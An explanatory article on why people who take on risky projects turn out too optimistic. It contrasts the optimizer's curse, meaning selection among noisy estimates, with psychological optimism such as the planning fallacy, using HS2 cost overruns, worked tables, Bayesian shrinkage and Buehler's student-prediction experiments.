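# Overoptimistic risk-takers: selection among noisy estimates or psychological optimism bias?

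## What needs explaining when risk-takers turn out too optimistic?

People who take on a risky project usually estimate beforehand what it will cost, how long it will take and what it will bring in. Researchers who later compare these estimates with the results often find that, among the projects that went ahead, the estimates were on average too favourable. One explanation, from psychology, is that people tend to overrate their own chances and underrate time, cost and danger. Another is statistical and requires no flaw in anyone's judgement. If people go ahead with the projects that look best, and how good a project looks depends partly on luck, they will disproportionately choose projects that looked better than they were.

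High Speed Two (HS2), a railway under construction between London and Birmingham, had early cost and schedule estimates that proved too optimistic. The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (Lovegrove, 2026) lists the published cost estimates for this stretch of line in 2019 prices, each including the largest contingency allowance used at the time. They rose from £20.5 billion in 2012 to £26.8 billion in 2013, £44.6 billion in 2020, £54 billion in 2023, £66 billion in 2024 and £82.2 billion in 2026. The government originally planned a longer railway, with onward legs to Leeds and Manchester. According to LBC's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039*, it first priced that whole network at £32.7 billion in 2011 prices and planned to start services in 2026. It has since cancelled the northern legs and now expects the first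 trains between 2036 and 2039.

Ministers formally approved High Speed Two in early 2020. Officials had advised them that the proposed budget included enough contingency to cover the cost increases seen in 70 to 75 per cent of comparable projects, so the project should go over budget only if it was among the worst quarter or so. The 2026 cost figure is 84 per cent higher than the 2020 one. According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), the Department for Transport has redone its 2020 appraisal with today's costs and found benefits of 30 to 40 pence for every pound spent, which it classes as "poor value for money". A more accurate estimate might well have stopped the railway in 2020, but it would not now, because the money already spent cannot be recovered and cancelling the line would also be expensive. The department now puts the benefits of finishing at 1.5 times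 the remaining costs or more.

### Estimates, errors and surprises

Here, the value of an option means its benefits minus its costs, so someone who underestimates the cost of a railway overestimates its value. The *estimate error* is an option's estimated value minus its true value, the value it would have if carried out as planned, so a positive error is an overestimate. *Post-decision surprise* is the realised value of a chosen option minus its estimated value, so a negative surprise is a disappointment. If nothing changes between the decision and the completion, the surprise is the error with its sign reversed.

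Lovegrove attributes HS2's higher costs partly to underestimation before the go-ahead and partly to a failure to control costs afterwards. The National Audit Office puts the increase since 2020 at £35.9 billion to £37.2 billion before inflation, and attributes it to changes of scope and inefficient delivery as well as underestimation. The disappointment therefore reflects both estimation error and events after the decision, but nobody has published a clear breakdown of how much each contributed.

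Some of the error in estimates is *noise*, which is random error that averages zero over all the candidates. For example, the ground may be harder than expected from the boreholes under one route and softer under another. An engineer can do everything right and still be off by a fifth in either direction.

A single disappointing railway therefore proves little, since some projects will be unlucky, but an average overrun across many projects needs explaining. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) cites a survey of 21 studies in which the average cost overrun ranged from nothing to 50 per cent. Bent Flyvbjerg, a much-cited researcher on large infrastructure projects, argued in 2009 that honest mistakes should scatter around zero, with overruns and underruns cancelling out. Since the recorded mistakes do not, he concluded that something other than honest error must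 be at work.

The natural argument has a gap, because noise averages to zero over all the candidates, but the records of overruns cover only the candidates that somebody chose.

### Six projects of equal value

Suppose a transport ministry is considering six projects and can fund two. Each would be worth £100 million, though nobody knows this. A different team estimates the value of each project, honestly and competently, and the six errors happen to add up to zero. The ministry then builds the two projects with the highest estimates.

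| Project | True value (£m) | Estimated value (£m) | Estimate error (£m) | Ministry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | −5 | Reject |
| B | 100 | 130 | +30 | Build |
| C | 100 | 80 | −20 | Reject |
| D | 100 | 105 | +5 | Reject |
| E | 100 | 70 | −30 | Reject |
| F | 100 | 120 | +20 | Build |
| Average of all six | 100 | 100 | 0 | |
| Average of B and F | 100 | 125 | +25 | |

The ministry expects £250 million of value from B and F and gets £200 million, so the average error over the two chosen projects is +£25 million and the average surprise is −£25 million. The average error over all six candidates is zero. If the ministry had built them all, it would have expected and received £600 million. An auditor who reviews the ministry's finished projects will conclude that its forecasts run a quarter too high, and the forecasters can reply that their forecasts are right on average.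 Both are correct, because the auditor is averaging over the chosen projects and the forecasters are averaging over all six.

The error before selection is the average error across all candidates, and the error after selection is the average across the chosen ones. In the table, the error after selection comes entirely from how the ministry chose. It was more likely to choose a project if the team's estimate was too high, and less likely if the estimate was too low.

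Eliasson and Fosgerau illustrate the mechanism with a similar example, in which all the projects have the same true payoff and only those whose forecasts exceed a threshold go ahead. Equal payoffs make the effect unusually stark. When projects differ in quality, some get high forecasts because they are good, so luck accounts for less of the selected projects' lead. But Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that the effect still appears whenever noisy forecasts have some influence on the choice, even if politics or habit has more.

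The ministry also rejected four projects whose estimates were, on average, £12.5 million too low, but it will never find this out because it won't build them. Indonesia's first high-speed line, between Jakarta and Bandung, is a real example of the same problem. In 2015 the government chose a Chinese proposal over a Japanese one. AsiaNews' *Jakarta chooses Beijing for the country’s first high-speed train* gives the estimates as $5.5 billion for the Chinese proposal and $6.2 billion for the Japanese. The line opened in October 2023, several years late, and cost $7.2 billion, according to The China Project's *Southeast Asia’s first high-speed railway opens in Indonesia after cost overruns* (2023). That is $1 billion more than the Japanese estimate, but the Japanese project might have overrun as well, so this doesn't show that it would have been cheaper.

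The Indonesian case is also more complicated than the table shows. Price mattered, but the Chinese side also asked for no government funding, and AsiaNews judged that this decided the deal. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, investigators have since opened a corruption inquiry, so corruption is a possible explanation as well as honest error.

Britain did not have six railways like HS2 to choose from, but Eliasson and Fosgerau argue that the example still applies, because a project that reaches the public has normally come through a long screening in which officials dropped other ideas at the first rough figures. For the largest projects, a traffic forecast alone can cost several hundred thousand euros, and nobody spends that on an idea that already looks poor. By the time anyone publishes an estimate, officials have chosen the project over others several times without leaving a record.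 This account is plausible but hard to check, because the early estimates for the abandoned ideas are mostly unavailable.

### Three accounts of what happened before the choice

Three explanations compete for the average overestimate among projects that went ahead, and they differ over what the estimates were like before anyone chose.

The first explanation is selection. The estimators' errors are unbiased, but the options they overestimate are more likely to be chosen. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who takes such estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed on average. The second is psychological optimism, in which estimators sincerely lean towards the favourable side from the start. In the planning fallacy, for example, people predict that their own task will go better than similar past tasks did, even though they know how those went. The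 third is strategic misrepresentation, in which somebody deliberately understates the costs or overstates the benefits to win approval.

All three explanations can produce the same record. The table shows the first, selection among noisy estimates. For the second, suppose there is no noise and every team sincerely overrates its project by £25 million. The ministry receives six estimates of £125 million, picks two at random, and falls £25 million short on each. For the third, suppose all six teams know their projects are worth £100 million. Four submit that figure, but the other two badly want to build and submit £130 million and £120 million, so the ministry builds those two. In all three cases the ministry expects £250 million and gets £200 million, and an auditor who saw only the finished projects would write the same report. The average overestimate among the chosen projects is always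 £25 million. Among all six projects, it is zero under selection, £25 million under shared optimism, and a little over £8 million when two teams inflate their figures.

Both explanations can be true at once. If sincere optimism added £10 million to every estimate in the table, the ministry would still build B and F, because the ranking would not change. The error would be £10 million before selection and £35 million after it. Blaming the whole £35 million on optimism would overstate its effect more than threefold, but putting it all down to selection would miss a real bias in the estimates.

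Eliasson and Fosgerau claim to have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument, but they say they have not refuted his conclusion. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception in transport planning. They argue that an average overrun among finished projects is not, by itself, part of that evidence.

### Why the answer matters

Politicians and auditors who find an overrun usually look for someone to blame. In *HS2 reset*, the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told Parliament in May 2026 that two thirds of the latest cost increase came from misunderstanding of the work, underestimation and inefficiency, which she said were within the control of the company building the line, some of its suppliers and previous governments. She attributed the rest to inflation. Lovegrove was more cautious about blaming people. In the UK government's review, he found no reason to doubt the integrity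 of the civil servants involved, but judged that their advice had rested on overly optimistic assumptions. He also said that members of the company's board had a duty to speak up if they believed its executives were suffering from optimism bias or "strategically misrepresenting" the position.

Those accusations differ in seriousness, and selection would add to the overrun without anyone being at fault. In the table, the teams behind B and F did work of the same quality as the teams behind C and E. A ministry that dismissed the first two teams for optimism and promoted the other two for prudence would be punishing and rewarding them for luck.

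The right correction also depends on the cause. If every estimator is too optimistic, every estimate needs adjusting, including those for projects the ministry is about to turn down. If the cause is selection, the estimates are right on average, and the mistake is accepting the winning ones without adjustment. If promoters are shading their figures, better forecasting methods will not help much while promoters still benefit from shading.

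Before HS2 was approved, the Department for Transport added an allowance to the starting cost estimate, based on what similar projects had ended up costing. Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, argues that no percentage could have corrected the starting estimate, because immature designs, long lists of exclusions and hopeful assumptions had already made it too low. Budzier runs the firm that supplied the department's analysis, so he has a reason to find fault with the starting estimate and not the method. His reasoning still holds, though, because an allowance that would correct an ordinary honest estimate is too small for one that somebody has pushed down to fit a budget.

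The two explanations also differ on whether the same people will err again. Under pure selection, the team behind project B has no tendency to overestimate, and its next estimate is as likely to be low as high. The ministry will still be disappointed, but by some other team, because it will again pick the highest estimates. An optimistic estimator, by contrast, will tend to overestimate on the next job too. The same distinction applies when people decide for themselves whether to go ahead. The AI developers who worry least about their work, for example, may be hopeful by temperament, or they may simply be the ones whose estimates happened to come out most favourable. People who misstate their figures on purpose are harder to predict from their record, since they will continue while it wins approval and can stop as soon as it doesn't.

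## How can selection alone make unbiased estimates look optimistic?

The six-project table shows that selection can produce an average overestimate, but not how large the effect usually is or when it goes away. Smith and Winkler, decision analysts then at Duke University, worked out both for the general case.

They define an option's true value as the figure analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000, while finding the true value might cost millions, so the study's estimate contains error. The estimates are unbiased if, for an option of any given true value, the errors of many such studies would average zero.

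### Three options worth nothing

Suppose a decision-maker has three options, each truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so on average she expects 0.85 but gets zero.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution of the highest estimate from the fact that the highest of three numbers is below some level only if all three are. Each estimate here has a one in two chance of falling below the true value of zero, so all three do one time in eight. The decision-maker therefore overestimates her chosen option seven times out of eight, although the analyst overestimates any particular option only half the time.

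Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment the *optimizer's curse*. It doesn't require the options to be equally good or the errors to follow a bell curve. The pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The pick's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the pick's error, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's error. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the best option's error averages zero, and the pick's error must average zero or more. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) show in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* that the pick's error averages more than zero whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

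### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Expected disappointment grows with the noise in the estimates. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors, so doubling the noise doubles it. If the standard deviation is £20 million, the expected disappointment is £17 million.

The expected disappointment also grows with the number of candidates, but each extra candidate adds less. With equal true values, it is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö put it at 1.74 for fifteen. It is zero when there is only one option and the decision-maker has to take it. The errors in the six-project table have a standard deviation of about £21 million, so the theory predicts that the top two of six equal projects would be overestimated by about £20 million each on average, a little less than the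 £25 million in the table.

Differences in true value reduce this bias. If one option is far better than the rest, noise rarely changes the ranking, and the decision-maker takes the same option whether its estimate comes out high or low. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values, such as −1, 0 and 1, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at 1. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces their original figures, which were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation.

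| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment, as first published | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The effect is in the direction the 2006 paper suggested, but it is much larger and fades more slowly. Some sources still use the old numbers, including Ben-Haim's notes.

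At a gap of 1, the decision-maker chooses the best option nearly three times out of four but is still disappointed by about half a standard deviation on average. This is partly because they sometimes choose the wrong option. The best option is also more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high, so even when they choose correctly, the estimate is too high on average.

Selection causes less overestimation when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but their ranking hardly changes. If two equally good options always have identical errors, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so there is no expected disappointment. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate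 is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the decision-maker picks the higher one.

### One project and a yes-or-no decision

Many people who take a risk are considering only one project rather than choosing among several. Selection still occurs, because they will turn the project down if their estimate is low.

Suppose a ministry considers a long series of projects one at a time and accepts every project with an estimated value above zero. The true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the true value plus independent noise, which also has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Calculating the average estimate among the accepted projects takes three steps.

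1. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and some noise. For independent quantities, the squares of the standard deviations add up, so the standard deviation of the estimates is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41.
2. The upper half of a bell curve centred on zero has an average of √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. The accepted projects are the upper half of the estimates, so their average estimate is 1.41 × 0.80 = 1.13.
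3. True value and noise have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half of the 1.13. The average true value of the accepted projects is 0.56, and their average error is also 0.56.

The ministry therefore expects twice as much as it gets from the projects it accepts, even though it never ranked projects against each other. A quarter of the accepted projects have a true value below zero. The rejected projects are underestimated by the same amount, with an average estimate of −1.13 and an average true value of −0.56.

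Selection biases the estimate of even a single candidate if the decision-maker can refuse it. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that selection bias is zero when there is only one candidate, but in their model the decision-maker always takes one of the candidates, so a single candidate involves no selection.

If the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.5, the average error among accepted projects falls from 0.56 to 0.18. A stricter standard increases the error. If the ministry accepts only projects with estimates above 1, at the original noise level, their average true value rises from 0.56 to 0.92, but their average estimate rises to 1.83, so the average error also rises from 0.56 to 0.92.

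The same thing can happen many times within one project. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) describes a problem that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu analysed in 2007, in which a decision-maker chooses between two options in each of many situations. If she always picks the better-looking option and adds up the estimates, the total is too high. Suppose a railway has 100 parts, and for each part the planners choose the better-looking of two equally good designs. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of £1 million, the planners should expect to overestimate the railway's total value by about £56 million, give or take £8 million. Random errors in the separate parts would mostly cancel out, but these don't, because each choice favours overestimates.

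### Why careful organisations keep being disappointed

Others had noticed the effect before Smith and Winkler named it. Keith Brown pointed it out in 1974 for companies' investment projects. In auctions it is known as the *winner's curse*, because the bidder who most overrates the prize tends to win it. The term *post-decision surprise* comes from J. Richard Harrison and James March's 1984 article on decisions in organisations, *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*.

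On a single project, error in the estimate is hard to separate from luck after the decision, such as a wet winter that delays the digging, because the project's true value is usually never revealed. Over many projects, this luck should cancel out, so the average surprise comes from errors in the estimates. Harrison and March pointed out that an organisation that always picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average.

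Smith and Winkler suggest that this may be why some executives distrust the analyses they are given. An executive may feel sceptical when a study that seems fair recommends an investment with a large expected profit. If earlier recommendations have disappointed her, she may suspect the analysts of bias. She is right to doubt the number, even though the analysts may be unbiased.

### Shrinking the estimates

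The correction is to pull each estimate towards the average of its class, by more the noisier it is. This is called *shrinkage*. Smith and Winkler derive it from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. The earlier belief, or *prior*, is in this case what the decision-maker knows about projects of this type before she sees the estimate for this one. If true values and noise both follow bell curves, the formula is:

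shrunk estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × class average, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values in the class, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the estimates are very precise, τ is close to zero, w is close to 1, and shrinking barely changes the estimate. If the estimates are mostly noise, w is close to zero and the decision-maker should mostly rely on the class average. If all the estimates are also too high by some known amount, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö subtract that amount first and then shrink.

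In the yes-or-no example, σ and τ are both 1 and the class average is zero, so w is one half. The accepted projects' average estimate of 1.13 shrinks to 0.56, which is their average true value, so the expected disappointment is zero. In the example of three options worth nothing, the true values don't vary, so σ and w are both zero, and every estimate shrinks to the correct value of zero.

This works because "unbiased" can mean two different things. The original estimates are unbiased for a given true value, so if many projects are truly worth 1, their estimates will average 1. But when the ministry decides, it knows the estimate and not the true value, so it needs to know what projects with that estimate are worth on average. The shrunk estimate is that average. In the yes-or-no example, projects with an estimate of 2 are worth 1 on average, because an estimate that high is usually partly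 luck. Since the ministry chooses by looking only at the estimates, and the shrunk figure is right on average for every possible set of estimates, no way of choosing among them can make it wrong on average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this without assuming bell curves, though other distributions need a different formula.

If all the candidates belong to the same class and their estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so the decision-maker picks the same option but expects less from it. When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice itself can change. The blogger titotal demonstrates this in *The best cause will disappoint you* by simulating 30 charities whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50 for half of the charities, which titotal calls grounded,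 and 200 for the other, speculative half. The true effects are no better in one half than in the other.

A donor who takes the highest estimate picks a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and would usually have done better with the top grounded one. Always choosing the top grounded charity saves nearly twice as many lives on average. The formula multiplies the grounded charities' estimates by 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200, and the speculative charities' estimates by 0.2. A speculative charity therefore needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With these weights, the donor picks a grounded charity about 90 per cent of the time and does better than with any of the simpler rules.

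The weight an estimate gets depends on its noise relative to the spread of true values. If one class of charities has estimates twice as noisy as another's, but its true effects also vary twice as much, estimates in both classes get the same weight, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to discount an option.

### When the prior is wrong

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment only if the decision-maker knows the class average, the spread of the true values and the amount of noise. She knows them in a simulation because she chose them, but in practice she has to estimate them and can get them wrong.

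Suppose the ministry in the yes-or-no example believes that true values vary twice as much as they do, so it uses a σ of 2. It then gives its estimates a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and expects 0.90 from the accepted projects but gets 0.56. If it believes true values vary half as much as they do, the weight is 0.2, and it expects 0.23 but still gets 0.56. The mistake affects only the forecast, not which projects the ministry accepts, because shrinking an estimate towards zero doesn't change its sign.

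A mistake about the class average is more serious. If the ministry thinks projects of this type are worth 1 on average when they are really worth 0, it will accept any project with an estimate above −1. It then builds about three quarters of the projects instead of half, and their average true value falls from 0.56 to 0.29. These projects fall short of the ministry's expectations by 0.5 on average, even though it shrank every estimate. The ministry was too hopeful before it saw any estimates, which is a form of optimism and not a selection effect.

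The average of finished projects tends to overstate the class average, because the ministry selected those projects too. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 500 decisions between six options each, with true values that averaged 3.00 and had a standard deviation of 1. When they estimated these two numbers from the chosen options alone, they got 4.13 and 0.73. The estimated average was too high because the chosen options really were better than the class as a whole. Shrinking the next set of estimates towards 4.13 would therefore pull them towards a number inflated by selection.

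Titotal lists other difficulties. The spread of analysts' estimates reflects both real differences and errors, and analysts rarely have good records of true effects to help separate the two. If the errors have a common source, a correction that treats them as independent will be too strong. Occasional huge errors make the overestimation worse, while occasional huge true values make it milder. Follow-up checks on the leading candidates may already have removed some of the error.

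GiveWell, which recommends charities, is an example of how hard it is to know how much correction is still needed. According to titotal, it makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse, partly because of these difficulties and partly because it believes its close scrutiny already reduces the problem. But it does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. Titotal thinks adding a full correction for the curse as well would be a mistake, since lucky trial results are one cause of the curse and the discount already allows for them. He is not fully convinced by GiveWell's defence, though, because GiveWell seems to judge each programme separately and so may still favour the more uncertain ones.

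Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends the same remedy, raised the more basic objection that it wasn't obvious where the prior should come from. One of them suggested that the remedy might just hide old mistakes behind new assumptions. That is a fair worry for a new kind of project with no finished examples, where the class average is little more than a guess, but less of one for roads or office buildings. Taking the estimate at face value also involves an assumption, because it sets w to 1, as if the estimates contained no noise or true values varied without limit.

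It still makes sense to choose by estimates. Gelman stresses that the decision-maker isn't making bad choices, only expecting too much from them. In the yes-or-no example, the accepted projects are worth 0.56 on average, compared with zero for projects accepted at random. In Smith and Winkler's simulation with a gap of 1, taking the highest estimate finds the best option 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random pick.

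Choosing projects by their estimates can be better than choosing at random but still worse than building nothing. Suppose the ministry is considering a worse class of projects, with an average true value of −1, and σ and τ are still both 1. If it accepts every project with an estimate above zero, the accepted projects have an average estimate of 0.83 and an average true value of −0.08. With the correct prior, the ministry would accept only projects with estimates above 1, about 8 per cent of the class, and their average true value would be 0.32.

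## What shows that people are optimistic even when nothing has been selected?

Noisy estimates lead to disappointment on average only if someone uses them to choose. To find optimism that selection cannot explain, researchers need predictions about tasks that people would have done regardless of what they predicted. Psychologists have collected many such predictions, mostly by asking students when they will finish their work.

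In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many schedules. They called this the *planning fallacy*. They accepted that wishful thinking is sometimes the cause, but said that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it.

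### Inside and outside views

A forecaster usually knows something about the case at hand, such as the plot of a new novel, and something about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when these are sparse and unreliable, and give too little weight to the outcomes of similar cases. Someone planning a task, for example, adds up the time each step needs. Kahneman and Tversky later called this the *inside view*, as Kahneman recounts in McKinsey Quarterly. Someone taking the *outside view* starts from how long similar tasks have taken.

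Kahneman and Tversky argue that the inside view gives answers that are too low, and not just noisy, because a plan usually describes the task going smoothly and there are many ways for it not to. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose there are 20 such threats, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a delay. A planner can correctly judge that each one probably won't cause a delay, but the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent.

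Planners know that plans slip, so they often add a margin. Kahneman and Tversky thought the margin is usually too small, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to where they started, an effect called *anchoring*. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which estate agents valued a house after visiting it and reading a ten-page booklet about it. The booklets differed only in the listing price, which the researchers varied at random by up to 11 per cent either way. The agents' valuations followed the listing price, though they insisted that it had no effect on them. Anchoring can pull an estimate up or down, so it produces optimism only when the starting figure is already optimistic, as it is when a plan assumes no delays.

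The way someone asks for a forecast can also affect the answer. An expert who is asked what a new product will cost to develop will probably break the cost into components. Kahneman and Tversky expected that if she were asked by what percentage it would exceed its budget, she would think of how far other products had exceeded theirs. This is the idea behind reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar finished projects.

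Kahneman and Tversky also described a mistake that is easy to confuse with optimism. An editor who thinks a manuscript is better than 95 per cent of the novels she reads will tend to predict that its sales will be in the top 5 per cent too. Sales are hard to predict, so she should shrink that guess towards the average. She will also guess too low for manuscripts she dislikes, so her errors can average zero over everything she reads. She is disappointed on average only because she publishes the ones she likes. The planning fallacy, by contrast, should make people too hopeful about a whole set of tasks, including the ones they would rather not do.

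The best-known example is Kahneman's own experience. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which he wrote with the management scholar Dan Lovallo, describes it, and the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes the story at length. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making in Israel. After about a year of work, each member wrote down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had done from the same stage. The expert said about 40 per cent had given up, and none of the others he could think of had finished in less than seven years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team ignored this and finished about eight years later.

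The expert already knew about the other teams but did not use this knowledge in his written estimate. The story is only one case, though, and Kahneman presumably remembered it because it was striking. The estimates came too late to influence the decision to start, but people who joined the team because they overrated the project might still have overrated it a year later.

Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they ignore past results. It also makes them too cautious about any single gamble, because they don't consider that gains on other gambles may offset its losses. Whether someone takes too much risk depends on which mistake is larger, so a person can be too optimistic about a good bet and still turn it down.

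In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tested part of this on 219 real projects and found that projects whose managers saw them as more unusual tended to perform worse. That fits the theory, but unusual projects may also be harder. The projects had all gone ahead, so the result can't show how optimistic managers are before anyone chooses which projects to pursue.

### Students predicting their own work

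Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) ran the most useful experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo and asked when they would hand in the thesis. The 33 who finished within the next two semesters had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The averages leave out the other four, who had still not finished, so the real gap was larger.

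The students also gave a best-case date, assuming that nothing went wrong, and a worst-case date, assuming that everything did. These averaged 27.4 and 48.6 days away. Their best guess was therefore much closer to their best case than to their actual time, and fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date. Although the predictions were too optimistic, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

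The students made their thesis predictions after they had taken the course on, so the predictions can't have caused them to take it. The next two studies may have involved some selection. Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to name one school task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. In another study, 78 students named a school project they planned to complete within two weeks. A student with several unfinished tasks will probably name one that she thinks will be quick, and she will have underestimated how long some of the tasks that look quick will take.

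The fourth study avoids this problem because nobody picked the task for looking quick. The researchers gave 123 students the same computer tutorial, which took about an hour, and a deadline of one or two weeks. The students took part for course credit and could do the tutorial whenever they liked, except on the first day. They predicted when they would finish, and the computer secretly recorded when they did.

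| Task | Who picked the task | Average prediction (days) | Average result (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | Course requirement | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School task for the coming week | Student | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other task for the coming week | Student | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project for the next two weeks | Student | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer tutorial, no prompting | Researchers | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
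| Computer tutorial, after recalling past work | Researchers | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Computer tutorial, after applying past work to this task | Researchers | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Students who received no prompting took 24 per cent longer to finish the tutorial than they had predicted, and about 70 per cent finished later than predicted. If their errors had been pure noise, about half should have finished early. Selection played no part, so this is shared optimism, though the students underestimated the time by only about a day.

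The students were too confident of meeting their predicted dates, which suggests that they were optimistic and not just giving the single most likely date. Those with tasks for the coming week were on average 74 per cent certain of finishing the school task by the predicted time and 70 per cent certain of finishing the other task, but 37 and 43 per cent did. Those with two-week projects were 84 per cent certain, and 44 per cent finished in time. The most likely date may be well before the average one, because delays can be very long while nobody can finish before they start. But someone who knowingly gave only the most likely date should have been less confident.

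The students may instead have made optimistic predictions to look diligent. To test this, the researchers told some of those with tasks for the coming week that the study was about the accuracy of predictions, and told the others only that it was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic. However, a comment on the blog post *Planning Fallacy* quotes Wikipedia's account of an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. This evidence is third-hand, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

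The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the optimism. The students with two-week projects thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 per cent were about problems that might come up, and 1 per cent were about past problems. This fits the inside view. But students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to mention past experience than those who finished late, and so few mentioned it that the comparison could hardly have detected a difference.

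The tutorial study tested the mechanism more directly. Some students first recalled how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments, typically about a day, but their predictions of when they would finish the tutorial were still too optimistic. Others also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen. This second group's predictions were right on average, so people seem able to remember their past delays without applying them to the present task. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that imagining a slower scenario might alone have had the same effect.

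The whole exercise removed the bias but didn't make individual predictions more accurate. Students who completed it were off by an average of 1.9 days in one direction or the other, compared with 1.8 days for those who had no prompting. Some students were too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic.

The outside view can also be wrong. All the groups finished the tutorial several days before the deadline, much earlier than they remembered finishing similar work, so anyone who had relied entirely on memory would have predicted too late a date. In the fifth study, other students predicted when the unprompted students would finish, after seeing those students' predictions along with their plans, their past record or both. These observers were four times as likely as the students doing the tutorial to mention problems that might arise. They predicted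 8.5 days on average, but the tutorial took 6.8, so they were too pessimistic by slightly more than the students had been too optimistic.

Researchers have found similar optimism outside this group of students. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. They also cite laboratory work in which people planning a list of errands overestimated how much they could do in the time available, even after repeated failures. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists further studies that found the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks, but the list doesn't show how often researchers looked for the bias and found nothing.

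### Three errors called overconfidence

Psychologists often treat the planning fallacy as one form of overconfidence. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that researchers have used this word for three different errors. *Overestimation* means rating your past or future performance too highly. *Overplacement* means ranking yourself too high relative to other people. *Overprecision* means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. For instance, when people give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the length of the Nile, the true figure falls inside it less than half the time.

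Overestimation and overplacement tend to appear on different kinds of tasks. On hard quizzes people overestimate their score but think they did worse than others, while on easy quizzes they underestimate their score but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that anyone is biased.

Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a typical quiz. She takes an easy one, gets 9, and feels that she got 9. She knows such feelings are unreliable, so she moves her guess only three quarters of the way from 5 to 9, to 8. Her own score is weaker evidence about other people's scores, so she moves her guess about them only halfway, to 7. If everyone scored 9 and reasoned like this, everyone would underestimate their own score by a point and think they had beaten the others by a point. On a hard quiz where everyone scored 1, they would all guess 2 for themselves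 and 3 for the others.

This is the same kind of shrinkage that corrects the optimizer's curse, and people's errors average zero over many quizzes. But a psychologist who uses only hard quizzes will find that people overestimate themselves, because she has selected the quizzes on which they do. Moore and Healy note that studies finding overestimation have tended to use difficult tasks.

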